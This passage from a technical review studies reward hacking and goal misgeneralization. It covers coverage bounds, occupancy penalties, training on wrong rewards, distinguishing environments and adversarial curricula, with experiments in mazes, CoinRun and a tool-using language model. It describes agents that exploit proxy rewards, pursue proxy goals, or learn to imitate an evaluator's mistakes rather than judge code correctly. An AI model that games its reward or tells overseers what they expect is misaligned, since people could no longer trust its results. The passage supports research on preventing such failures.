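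gain in true reward ≥ [ gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ] / ρ.

With ρ = 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.63 standard deviations. The badly covered policy in the table of four entries has a χ² of 80 relative to the data, so the formula guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain is more than 3.9. A small average error on the base policy's behaviour therefore rules out reward hacking if the new policy's occupancy stays close to the base policy's.

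This suggests a penalty on the square root of χ². RLHF instead penalizes differences between action probabilities, which can miss small changes that add up over time. In a simulation of diabetes treatment where the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin, giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the action probabilities, but glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties based only on action probabilities fail to guarantee an improvement in general. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

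They tested the penalties in five environments, using a second neural network to estimate the occupancy ratios. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
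| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty prevented reward hacking in all five settings, but in the pandemic simulation it allowed only a small part of the possible improvement, presumably because the best policies are far from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the strength of each penalty by the true reward of the resulting policy, which a designer couldn't do without knowing that reward.

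### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

A policy can do well even when its reward contains no information about the task. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents offline, using five algorithms, two of them provably pessimistic. The training data came from 15 datasets of simulated robots in the D4RL benchmark and 15 robot-arm tasks in Meta-World. For some agents, they replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards.

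The robots' true reward is mainly for moving forward quickly. These are scores for ATAC, one of the two provably pessimistic algorithms, on a scale where an expert scores about 100:

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 72.7 |
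| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 |

The hopper is a one-legged robot, and its episodes end when it falls. On the first dataset, agents penalized for moving forward did better than agents trained on the true reward. The penalized agents stayed up for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the data.

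Pessimism explains this. Suppose that each recorded step has a reward of −0.5, the learner counts every step missing from the data as −2, and γ is 0.99. Staying within the data forever has a value of −50. If the hopper falls after 100 steps and the data don't show what follows, the value is about −105. So the learner avoids falling even though every step has a negative reward. If hopping forward is the only way to stay upright in the data, the learner hops forward.

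Li and colleagues prove a general version. Under single-policy concentrability and some technical conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximizing the recorded reward, whether or not it is correct, while staying within the states and actions in the data. They call the data positively biased if, for every wrong reward under consideration, every near-solution of this problem has a true return within ε of the optimum. If the data is positively biased, the learned policy's regret is at most ε plus a term that shrinks with more data and more pessimism.

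The guarantee here depends mostly on positive bias, which comes close to assuming that every policy that stays within the data is a good one. Data have this bias if an optimal policy produced all of them, because a policy can then stay within the data only by copying the optimal one. Mediocre data can also have it if bad attempts end early, as when the hopper falls. In the robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues marked successful attempts as lasting forever and cut off failed ones after 500 steps. Without those marks, the data would generally not have this bias.

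### Where the effect failed

The effect is weaker in the last two rows of the table. The medium-replay data come from many different policies, so a policy can stay within them and perform well or badly. Half-cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate their quality, and the mixed dataset in the table contains complete episodes with scores from 0 to nearly 100. The effect also depends on the algorithm. CQL, a popular method, scored 81.4 on the medium walker data with the true reward but 2.0 with zero reward.

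Some details of the experiments favour the wrong rewards. Li and colleagues removed the recorded steps in which the hopper or walker fell, but only for the runs with wrong rewards. On data from a random hopper, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 30.5 with the negated one, but removing the falls raised the true-reward score to 18.8. On the medium hopper data, the true reward with falls removed gave 88.1, still below the agents with wrong rewards. Li and colleagues also used true scores to tune the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward. The results therefore show what pessimism can achieve, but a designer without the true reward could not tune this way and might not match them.

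A related experiment used the true reward but removed every unsafe step from the data. By the benchmark's standard, ATAC was safe in 9 of 16 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialized algorithm in each task. It far exceeded the benchmark's limit in all four tasks that involved driving in circles.

Later work also suggests that good results on these benchmarks don't depend much on the reward. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) constructs a reward from the data alone, based on how well one neural network predicts another's output, and reports results on D4RL competitive with methods that use the true reward. But the constructed reward favours steps that resemble an expert's, so these results don't test what happens when the reward is wrong.

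### What the behaviour says about the goal

Broad coverage limits the harm from a reward that is nearly right, because a smaller C_all gives a smaller bound, 2 C_all η / (1 − γ). But if the reward is badly wrong, broad coverage can increase the harm, because it gives a pessimistic learner more ways to pursue that reward without leaving the data. Li and colleagues conclude that collecting more diverse data can hurt when no good reward is available.

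Narrow data also make it hard to infer a goal from behaviour. The hopper agents trained on the true reward and on its negative both hopped forward and scored well. If all the recorded mice had run to cheese in the corner, a sufficiently pessimistic mouse trained on zero reward would run there too.

Li and colleagues therefore recommend also training agents on wrong rewards as a control. If these agents score as well as the one trained on the true reward, that agent's good score is not evidence that it learned the intended goal.

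## How does coverage of environments limit the harm of a proxy goal?

A dataset can have the best possible coverage coefficient without distinguishing the intended goal from a proxy. If the cheese is always at the left end of the five-square corridor during training, and all the data come from an expert who seeks the cheese, then the data match the optimal policy's occupancy measure. C* is therefore 1, the value that *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* associates with expert data. A policy that seeks the left end takes the same steps, so its coefficient is also 1.

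Exploring these corridors more broadly doesn't distinguish "reach the cheese" from "reach the left end". Suppose the data contain, in equal shares, the moves left and right from each of the four squares without cheese, plus waiting in the finished state. That makes nine entries, so no policy's coefficient can exceed 9. The recorded reward is 1 for the step onto the left end and 0 for everything else. Both goals predict all nine rewards correctly, even with unlimited records.

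Varying the walls doesn't separate the two goals either, as long as the cheese stays in the corner. Langosco and colleagues trained their mouse in randomly generated mazes, so it learned to navigate. They argue that goal misgeneralization requires such variety, because an agent trained without it tends to memorize a sequence of moves that fails in any new maze.

In each of these cases, the coefficient compares behaviour in the training mazes with data from the same mazes. It can provide information about goals only if it compares that data with behaviour in the mazes the mouse will meet in deployment.

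### Adding the environment to the ratio

A policy can't influence which environment it gets, because chance picks it at the start of the episode, as in *Explore-Go* (2024). Let p_train(c) and p_dep(c) be the probabilities of environment c in training and deployment, and let μ_c be the distribution of the data within that environment. The density ratio then has two factors:

d^π_dep(c,s,a) / μ(c,s,a) = [ p_dep(c) / p_train(c) ] × [ d^π_c(s,a) / μ_c(s,a) ].

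The ratio of environment probabilities is the same for every policy, and its largest value is the environment ratio, K. So any difference between single-policy and all-policy coverage comes from the other factor, which compares behaviour within an environment.

The coefficient within any environment is at least 1, so

K ≤ C* ≤ C_all ≤ K × (the largest coefficient within any environment).

If the cheese is at the right end in 1% of training corridors and 50% of deployment corridors, K is 0.50/0.01 = 50. If the nine entries have equal shares in every corridor, all the coefficients lie between 50 and 450. More careful exploration could lower the 450, but only a different mix of corridors could lower the 50. If the cheese is never at the right end in training, K and all the coefficients are infinite.

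An agent that trains online collects its own data. For the episodes a policy produces, μ_c equals d^π_c, so the behaviour ratio is 1 and the policy's coefficient is K.

K compares the distributions of training and deployment mazes, so if a program generates both in the same way, K is 1 even if no deployment maze came up in training. The number of training mazes still matters, because a small sample may misrepresent the program's output. If 2% of the program's mazes have the cheese away from the corner, a sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of containing none of them.

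*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* treats the two kinds of coverage separately. For data from n environments, it bounds the loss of one of its algorithms by a quantity of the order of

√(log 𝒩 / n) + the average, over the n environments, of the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path,

where 𝒩 measures the size of the class of policies. More records from the same environments reduce only the uncertainty term. Reducing the square root requires new environments, and halving it requires four times as many. This bound assumes that the test environments come from the same distribution as the training environments, so it describes the case K = 1.

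### From training regret to deployment regret

When K is larger than 1 but finite, it limits how much worse a policy can do in deployment than in training. Let Reg_c(π) be the policy's regret in environment c. For a policy that observes its environment, the regret over a distribution is the average of these values, so

Reg_dep(π) = Σ p_dep(c) Reg_c(π) = Σ [ p_dep(c) / p_train(c) ] p_train(c) Reg_c(π) ≤ K Σ p_train(c) Reg_c(π) = K · Reg_train(π).

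This is the earlier change-of-measure argument, with environments in place of states and actions, and regret in place of error. (A policy that can't observe its environment may need to do badly in some environments to do well in others, and the bound then needs a correction.)

The inequality holds whatever goal the policy pursues. With K = 50, a policy whose training regret is 0.001 has a deployment regret of at most 0.05, so even if it pursues a proxy goal, it loses little of the intended reward on average.

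The tightness of the bound depends on where the policy makes its mistakes. The policy that always seeks the left end has an average regret of 0.009 in training and 0.45 in deployment, exactly 50 times as much. Another policy seeks the cheese but sets off in the wrong direction once in every 19 episodes and then turns back. Each mistake delays the cheese by two steps and causes a regret of 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171, so its average training regret is also 0.009. But it makes this mistake equally often in every corridor, so its deployment regret is 0.009 as well.

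The bound gives 0.45 for both policies, which is far above the clumsy policy's actual regret. A proxy goal is close to the worst case because it causes no regret in most training environments and its regret is concentrated in the ones that become more common.

Bounds of this form already exist in research on in-context reinforcement learning. There, a transformer trains on many decision tasks and then learns a new one from a record of its own past steps, with no further change to its weights. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that if no test task is more than K times as likely in testing as in training, the regret that the model accumulates over M episodes is at most of the order of

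K H^{3/2} S √(AM),

ignoring logarithms, for episodes of H steps with S states and A actions. This is the regret of an agent that is still learning, but the step from training to test tasks is the same, and *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024) writes it out for a different training method.

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) calls the dependence on this ratio pessimistic and suggests looking for structural assumptions that would avoid it. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* reports early signs of generalization to tasks outside the training distribution, where the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. A policy may therefore still do well when K is large, but low regret in training doesn't guarantee that it will.

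### When a few environments are missing from training

One rare environment that never comes up in training is enough to make K infinite. If returns lie between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed 1 in any environment, and a version of the bound survives:

Reg_dep(π) ≤ N · Reg_train(π) + Pr_dep[ p_dep(c) / p_train(c) > N ].

This is the earlier coverage-profile bound, applied to regret over environments. It holds for every N, so a designer can use whichever value gives the lowest result. Here is an example with four kinds of maze:

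| Position of the cheese | Share in training | Share in deployment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner | 94.9% | 50% | 0.53 |
| Near the corner | 5% | 40% | 8 |
| On the far side | 0.1% | 9% | 90 |
| Behind a door | 0 | 1% | Infinite |

Suppose the training regret is 0.005. With N = 8, the bound is 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14, and with N = 90 it is 0.45 + 0.01 = 0.46. If further training reduces the regret to 0.0005, the bounds become 0.104 and 0.055, so N = 90 now gives the lower bound. More training can't bring the bound below 0.01, the share of mazes with the cheese behind a door.

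A designer usually has only a forecast of the deployment environments. Chen and colleagues prove a chain rule for coverage profiles that helps here. Let Cov_N(P ‖ Q) be the probability under P that P's ratio to Q exceeds N. For N and M of at least 2, the rule gives

Cov_NM(deployment ‖ training) ≤ M · Cov_N(forecast ‖ training) + Cov_M(deployment ‖ forecast).

Suppose no environment is more than 10 times as common in the forecast as in training, and 1% of deployment consists of environments more than 5 times as common as forecast. Then at most 1% of deployment consists of environments more than 50 times as common as in training. If the forecast had instead put 0.1% of its probability on environments more than 10 times as common as in training, that limit would rise to 1.5%.

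### Environments that distinguish the goals

K treats all environments alike, including the many in which a proxy does no harm. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead classify environments by what happens there to a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal:

- In a non-distinguishing environment, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal.
- In an L-distinguishing environment, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than L short of the best return for the intended goal.

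These definitions treat the two goals differently. Suppose the cheese lies on the only path to the corner and the episode continues after the mouse eats it. Every mouse that takes this path to the corner gets the cheese as soon as possible, so the maze is non-distinguishing. A mouse that stops at the cheese would do badly on the proxy goal, but the maze is still non-distinguishing because the definitions concern whether training discourages the proxy.

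An open room may have many shortest paths to the corner, only some of which cross the cheese. This room is distinguishing because a mouse can take a shortest path to the corner and still miss the cheese. But a particular corner-seeking mouse might happen to take a path that crosses the cheese, and training in this room would not discourage that mouse.

In the model of the shift from training to deployment, a share α of training environments and a larger share β of deployment environments are L-distinguishing, and all the others are non-distinguishing. The model therefore leaves out environments where pursuing the proxy does some harm but never more than L. Goal misgeneralization is most likely when α is close to 0, and it does the most harm when β is close to 1.

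### When a near-optimal policy can pursue the proxy

Training rarely finds the best policy exactly, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it ends with a policy whose average training return is within ε of the best possible. Their first theorem is that, for returns between 0 and 1, if α ≤ ε, then at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy goal throughout deployment and has deployment regret of more than βL.

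The proof constructs the policy:

1. In each distinguishing environment, follow a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal and loses more than L on the intended goal. The definition guarantees that one exists.
2. In every other environment, follow any policy that is optimal for the proxy goal. By definition, it is also optimal for the intended goal.
3. In training, the regret is zero outside the distinguishing environments and at most 1 inside them, so its average is at most α. Since α ≤ ε, the policy is near-optimal.
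4. In deployment, the policy loses more than L in a share β of environments, so its regret is more than βL.

The construction requires a policy that can distinguish between environments, because it may have to act differently in two mazes that look the same from the mouse's position.

The condition α ≤ ε allows for the worst case, in which pursuing the proxy loses the entire return in every distinguishing environment. If the loss is smaller, a proxy-seeking policy can remain near-optimal at a larger α.

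### When training excludes the proxy

The same arithmetic gives a condition for ruling a policy out. If a policy loses at least L in every distinguishing environment, its training regret is at least αL. When

αL > ε,

it isn't near-optimal, so a training process that reaches its target can't end with it.

For example, let ε = 0.01, L = 0.5 and β = 1, meaning that every deployment environment is distinguishing. The threshold is then α = 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If the distinguishing environments occur in the same proportions in training and deployment, K equals β/α, which is 50 at the threshold. The table compares cases on either side of the threshold. Its last column gives the most that a near-optimal policy can lose in deployment, which is Kε capped at 1.

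| Training share α | K | Training regret of a policy that loses 0.5 | Does training exclude it? | Largest possible deployment regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.0005 | No | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.005 | No | 1 |
| 2% | 50 | 0.01 | No, but only just | 0.5 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.025 | Yes | 0.2 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.1 |

At the threshold, the largest possible deployment regret is 0.5, which equals the proxy-seeking policy's loss. Since K = β/α, the condition αL > ε is equivalent to Kε < βL, so the exclusion threshold is the environment-ratio bound applied to one particular policy.

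Between α = 1% and α = 2%, whether a policy is near-optimal in training depends on how much it loses in each distinguishing environment. At α = 1.5%, a policy that loses 0.5 in each has a training regret of 0.0075 and is still near-optimal, but a policy that loses the full 1 has a regret of 0.015 and is not near-optimal.

Proxies that lose less return are harder to exclude. One task from Abdel Sadek and colleagues rewards a mouse for opening chests with keys. Chests outnumber keys in most training mazes, so collecting every key is a good strategy there, but it wastes time when keys outnumber chests. If this delays each chest by 35 steps and γ is 0.99, the mouse loses about 30% of its return. If the best return is close to 1 and ε = 0.01, the threshold rises to about 3.3%.

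Better training lowers ε, and the threshold falls in proportion. With ε = 0.001 and L = 0.5, a share of just over 0.2% is enough. Under perfect optimization (ε = 0), any positive share is enough.

### Policies that pursue the proxy only sometimes

The exclusion condition applies only to policies that lose at least L in every distinguishing environment. At α = 5%, the policy in the table is no longer near-optimal. But a policy that seeks the corner in 40% of the distinguishing mazes and the cheese in the others has a training regret of 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.01, so it remains near-optimal. If deployment has the same mix of distinguishing mazes, this policy loses 0.2 on average there, which is the limit in the table.

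A policy's loss in deployment can be larger if the mix of distinguishing mazes changes. Suppose the cheese is behind the mouse's starting point in one distinguishing maze out of 50. These mazes make up 0.1% of training, but suppose they make up all of deployment. Distinguishing mazes as a whole are still 5% of training, well above the threshold. Yet a policy that ignores the cheese only when it is behind the start has a training regret of 0.0005 and a deployment regret of 0.5. K rises from 20 to 1,000 because it compares the deployment and training shares of each environment separately.

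A designer therefore can't rely on α alone. Computing it also requires knowing the proxy, since each proxy has its own distinguishing environments. K requires no list of proxies, and a small enough K limits the harm from all of them at once. (Minimax-regret training avoids the need for a list in another way, by searching for the environments where the current policy has the most regret.)

### Correct rewards in rare environments

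All of this assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and note that in practice reward functions may be wrong in precisely these unusual cases. Suppose that in a fifth of the distinguishing training mazes the reward mistakenly goes to a mouse in the corner. The corner-seeker has no measured regret in those mazes, so its overall measured regret falls by a fifth. In the example with ε = 0.01 and L = 0.5, the threshold rises from 2% to 2.5%. If the reward is wrong in all of the distinguishing mazes, no number of them will exclude the corner-seeker.

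Friedl and colleagues describe a case where this is hard to avoid. An agent learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. If all the training code is simple, the labels are always right, so the goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" both fit them perfectly. The two goals differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Adding such code to the training set, with the engineer's labels, would reward the wrong goal.

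Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes in training are regular enough to learn, every agent that remains optimal for the training reward under all distribution shifts imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, a training method that doesn't favor some optimal agents over others may still produce an agent that imitates the evaluator. Training on the difficult code helps only if the designer knows the right answers from another source, for instance because someone planted the bugs deliberately.

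### Which policy training finds

The theorem is about which policies are near-optimal, so it can't be used to predict which of them a network will learn. Below the threshold, a network may still learn to seek the cheese. Langosco and colleagues argue that the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favor some solutions over others that fit equally well. They expect a proxy to have an advantage if it depends on simpler features than the intended goal or gives rewards more often.

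In one experiment, a mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. Training only on yellow lines fit both preferences equally well, so a coverage coefficient couldn't have predicted this result.

Above the threshold, the exclusion is only as reliable as the assumed value of ε. If the designer assumes a regret of 0.01 but training stops at 0.03, the threshold in the main example is 6% instead of 2%.

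### When no training environment distinguishes the goals

At α = 0, the proxy-seeking policy has no training regret, so better optimization can't exclude it. K is infinite if β is positive, but the tail version of the bound still limits the harm to β, provided that every non-distinguishing environment in deployment also occurs in training and the policy has no regret in those environments. That limit is reassuring if distinguishing environments make up 1% of deployment, but not if they make up all of it.

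Guarantees for this case require knowledge of how environments are related. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) studies agents that train in a single environment and are tested in others, using structural assumptions to connect them. In the corridor, a designer could restrict the learner to reward functions that depend only on the distance between the mouse and the cheese. That restriction alone would rule out "reach the left end" even if the cheese were at the left end in every training corridor, though the coefficient would still be infinite.

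## What share of distinguishing environments did agents need in experiments?

In experiments with simple games and a fixed mix of training environments, agents learned the intended goal once between 1% and 10% of those environments distinguished it from the proxy. The environment ratio doesn't predict where in that range a task will fall. A training method that searches for the agent's mistakes can succeed with a share as small as 1 in 100,000.

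### Moving the coin in CoinRun

The coin experiment mentioned earlier comes from Langosco and colleagues, who first posted their results in 2021. In the game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always next to the wall at the right end. In tests with the coin in random places, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level.

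The researchers counted two kinds of failure to separate the wrong goal from incompetence. An agent that died or got stuck had failed in capability, while one that reached the end without the coin had pursued the wrong goal. Because an agent can also run into the coin by accident, they worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Even agents that had always found the coin at the end in training missed it somewhat less often than that, so they didn't ignore it completely.

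Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the number of agents that ran past the coin, and larger shares reduced it further. If the coin is placed randomly in every deployment level, the environment ratio K at a share of 2% is about 50.

"Reach the end" describes the proxy only roughly. When the agent could pass through the end wall, it kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. That part had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions, and each proxy has its own distinguishing environments.

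In a related maze experiment, the cheese appeared at random within a region around the top-right corner. Agents did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but they still relied on the location until the region was quite large. K was infinite for every region smaller than the whole maze, so it didn't reflect this improvement.

### Three tasks in small mazes

Langosco and colleagues tested no positive share below 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with shares between 0.001% and 10%, and used 0% and 100% as baselines. Their mazes are 13 by 13 squares, each square has a 25% chance of being a wall, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps.

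| Task | Proxy goal | Most training mazes | Distinguishing mazes | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

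The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids that mark the positions of the walls, the mouse and each kind of object. A convolutional network, a type often used for images, turns these grids into action probabilities. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. The last column of the table is for domain randomization, which draws new mazes from a fixed distribution for every update.

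Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested each agent on 256 distinguishing mazes, where a low return could mean either the wrong goal or poor navigation. The agents earned high returns in the non-distinguishing mazes, so they could navigate. In the distinguishing mazes, the agents with low true returns had high proxy returns, which showed that they had the wrong goal. For keys and chests, where the proxy is harder to score, the researchers counted the keys that the mouse was carrying. Carrying more than three is a sign of the wrong goal, because there are only three chests to open.

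The true share of useful mazes is slightly lower than the table shows. About 7% of the mazes with randomly placed cheese can't be solved because walls block the way, and the agent learns nothing about its goal from these.

Even a small share can mean thousands of mazes. Each update used 256 mazes and 32,768 steps, so 200 million steps include about 1.56 million mazes. At a share of 1%, the mouse in the first task trained on about 15,000 mazes with the cheese away from the corner and still learned to go to the corner.

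### The same ratio with different outcomes

All the test mazes come from the distinguishing generator, so K is 1 divided by the share of training mazes that come from it. At a share of 1%, K is about 100 in all three tasks, yet agents learned the intended goal in the dish task and the proxy goal in the other two. K alone therefore doesn't predict which goal an agent learns.

This is consistent with the bound on deployment regret. At this share, a mouse that always seeks the corner has a training regret of just under 0.01, so the bound allows both outcomes unless training is very precise.

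The exclusion condition from the previous section, αL > ε, also depends on how much return the proxy loses (L) and how close training gets to the best return (ε). In keys and chests, L may be small. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used γ = 0.999, so a detour that delays every chest by 35 steps reduces the return by only about 3.4%, although a mouse that runs out of time loses all the reward from its unopened chests. In the dish task, reaching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes there first gets nothing. A mouse that goes to the corner can still leave and find the cheese, which may weaken the training signal against going there, but the experiments didn't test this explanation.

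### Longer training

Longer training should lower ε, and with it the share of distinguishing environments needed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in the dish task. At a share of 0.1%, agents pursued the dish after 200 million steps but gradually stopped with further training. At lower shares, extra training helped less and less. Even after 1.5 billion steps, domain randomization was less reliable than most of the adversarial methods were after 200 million.

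Longer training can also make things worse if there are no distinguishing examples. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026) reports this for a toy model of audio and video generation, which isn't a reinforcement learning agent. More training moved the model towards the true cause when a misleading feature matched that cause up to 95% of the time, but made the model rely even more on the misleading feature when the match was perfect.

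A follow-up study of the corner task helps explain why training length matters. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of network but removed the inner walls and trained with a simpler algorithm. They placed the cheese at random in 40% to 70% of episodes. In a typical run at 60%, the mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the top-left corner and took the cheese only if it lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Each stage lasted a long time and ended abruptly. Stopping training during the second stage would have produced a mouse that sought the corner, even though the cheese was placed at random in most episodes.

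Elliott and colleagues explain these stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity. They measure a policy's complexity by its local learning coefficient λ, which is lower if a larger region of network weights gives nearly the same regret. For an idealized Bayesian learner that has seen n episodes, a simpler policy can win despite a higher regret if

difference in λ > (n / log n) × difference in regret.

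Their average estimates of λ were 126 for the corner-seeking stage and 329 for the cheese-seeking stage, a difference of about 200. If seeking the corner adds 0.01 to average regret, the formula predicts a switch after about 250,000 episodes. If it adds only 0.001, for instance because distinguishing mazes are ten times rarer, the switch comes after about 3 million. A rare loss could therefore leave the simpler goal in place for a very long time, though these numbers are only illustrative because nobody has yet worked out how closely ordinary training follows the Bayesian formula.

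### What the agent sees

Changing the agent's observations gave the clearest evidence that K is not enough. In the main dish experiments, six of the grids in the agent's observations marked the dish and one marked the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the runs with different numbers of dish grids. With one dish grid, agents were fairly robust even at small shares of distinguishing environments. With more, domain randomization became much more likely to produce dish-seeking agents.

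The extra grids are copies, so they add no information, and the mazes and their probabilities stay the same. Any coefficient computed from the mix of mazes is therefore the same regardless of the number of grids. Adding grids does change the inductive bias, because a network can learn a feature more easily when the feature appears in many of its inputs.

### Minimax expected regret

Instead of fixing the mix of mazes, the designer can let an adversary choose it. Minimax expected regret is the objective of finding a policy whose regret is as small as possible under the distribution that is worst for that policy:

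minimize over π: max over Λ of Reg_Λ(π),

where Λ is any distribution over the available environments. If the mouse ignores the cheese when it is away from the corner, the worst distribution consists of mazes like that, and the mouse's regret is large.

The second theorem from Abdel Sadek and colleagues is that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum has a deployment regret of at most ε. The proof is short:

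1. The policy observes its environment, so some policy is optimal in every environment and has no regret under any distribution. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0.
2. A policy within ε of this optimum has a regret of at most ε under its worst distribution, and so under every other distribution too.
3. The deployment distribution is one of these.

A policy whose worst-case regret is 0.01 can lose at most 0.01 in deployment, however rare the distinguishing mazes were in the original distribution, because neither the training share α nor K appears in the result. Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best return under every distribution is within ε of the minimax optimum.

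If the adversary finds only a distribution whose regret is within η of the maximum, the limit becomes ε + η. If the agent can't observe everything about its environment, the guarantee can weaken further, because even the best policy may have some regret. The theorem also requires the adversary to have access to the deployment environments and to a correct reward in them.

The results depend on the adversary maximizing regret rather than simply minimizing the agent's return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried minimizing return in the corner task, and for most training shares about 80% of the mazes that the adversary kept were unsolvable. No policy can get any reward in such a maze, so the agent learns nothing from it. The resulting agents did badly even when the cheese was in the corner. Regret is zero in an unsolvable maze, so an adversary that maximizes regret and measures it correctly doesn't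 favor such mazes.

### Two adversarial methods

Finding the exact worst distribution is impractical, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two approximate methods. Both keep a collection of 4,096 mazes with high estimated regret and train the agent on mazes from it.

Robust prioritized level replay (PLR⊥) draws new mazes from the original distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates. It can make a rare kind of maze more common in training, but only after drawing one.

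ACCEL also edits the mazes it has just used. In the main experiments, an edit could add or remove a wall or move an object, but it couldn't turn a non-distinguishing maze into a distinguishing one. Once ACCEL finds a maze with the cheese away from the corner, it can fill its collection with variations of that maze.

Both methods need an estimate of regret. One estimator subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return achieved on a maze so far. The other subtracts it from the maze's true maximum return, which a separate program calculates from the layout. A designer would rarely have such a program for a realistic task.

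In most cases, both methods raised the share of distinguishing mazes well above its original level, and agents learned the intended goal at original shares where domain randomization failed. In the corner task, every adversarial method succeeded at an original share of 1%. ACCEL with the true maximum did well in all three tasks at every positive share tested. At the lowest share, 0.001%, the roughly 1.5 million new mazes it received in the corner task would have included about 16 distinguishing ones.

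PLR⊥ with estimated maximum returns was the least robust combination overall. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese around a single maze, some agents failed only when it was in particular positions. The adversarial runs took about twice as long as domain randomization because estimating regret requires extra episodes that don't count as training steps.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

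In keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated maximum returns did worse than domain randomization. Suppose the best policy can open all three chests in a maze, but the mouse has never opened more than one there and now opens one every time. Its highest return so far equals its current return, so the estimated regret is zero even though the mouse is missing two chests. The adversary then discards the maze, although the mouse needs to train on mazes of this kind.

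Distinguishing mazes are prone to this error because they contain few chests, so the mouse rarely gets a high return by luck. ACCEL seems to have been affected more than PLR⊥ because its edits let it move further towards mazes with misleading estimates. This corresponds to a large η in the theorem.

### Starting with no distinguishing mazes

If the original distribution contains no distinguishing mazes and the edits can't create any, neither adversary can help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese anywhere or change the numbers of keys and chests. This version filled its collection with distinguishing mazes even when the original distribution contained none, and could prevent goal misgeneralization.

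K is infinite here if we calculate it from the original distribution, but finite if we use the mazes the agent trained on. A designer who uses an adversary therefore has to calculate K from a record of the training mazes. The edits also required knowledge of the task, because someone had to decide that the position of the cheese could vary, although nobody had to know that the agent would otherwise learn to seek the corner.

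### Similar tests in language models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, varied the share of counterexamples for a 7-billion-parameter language model that could search the web or run code. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a search, and 500 maths questions, which don't. Some questions included an irrelevant cue, an instruction to put the final answer between tags. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the search rate on two sets of maths questions.

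| Cued training questions that were factual | Cued training questions that were maths | Extra searches, DeepMath | Extra searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 40% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

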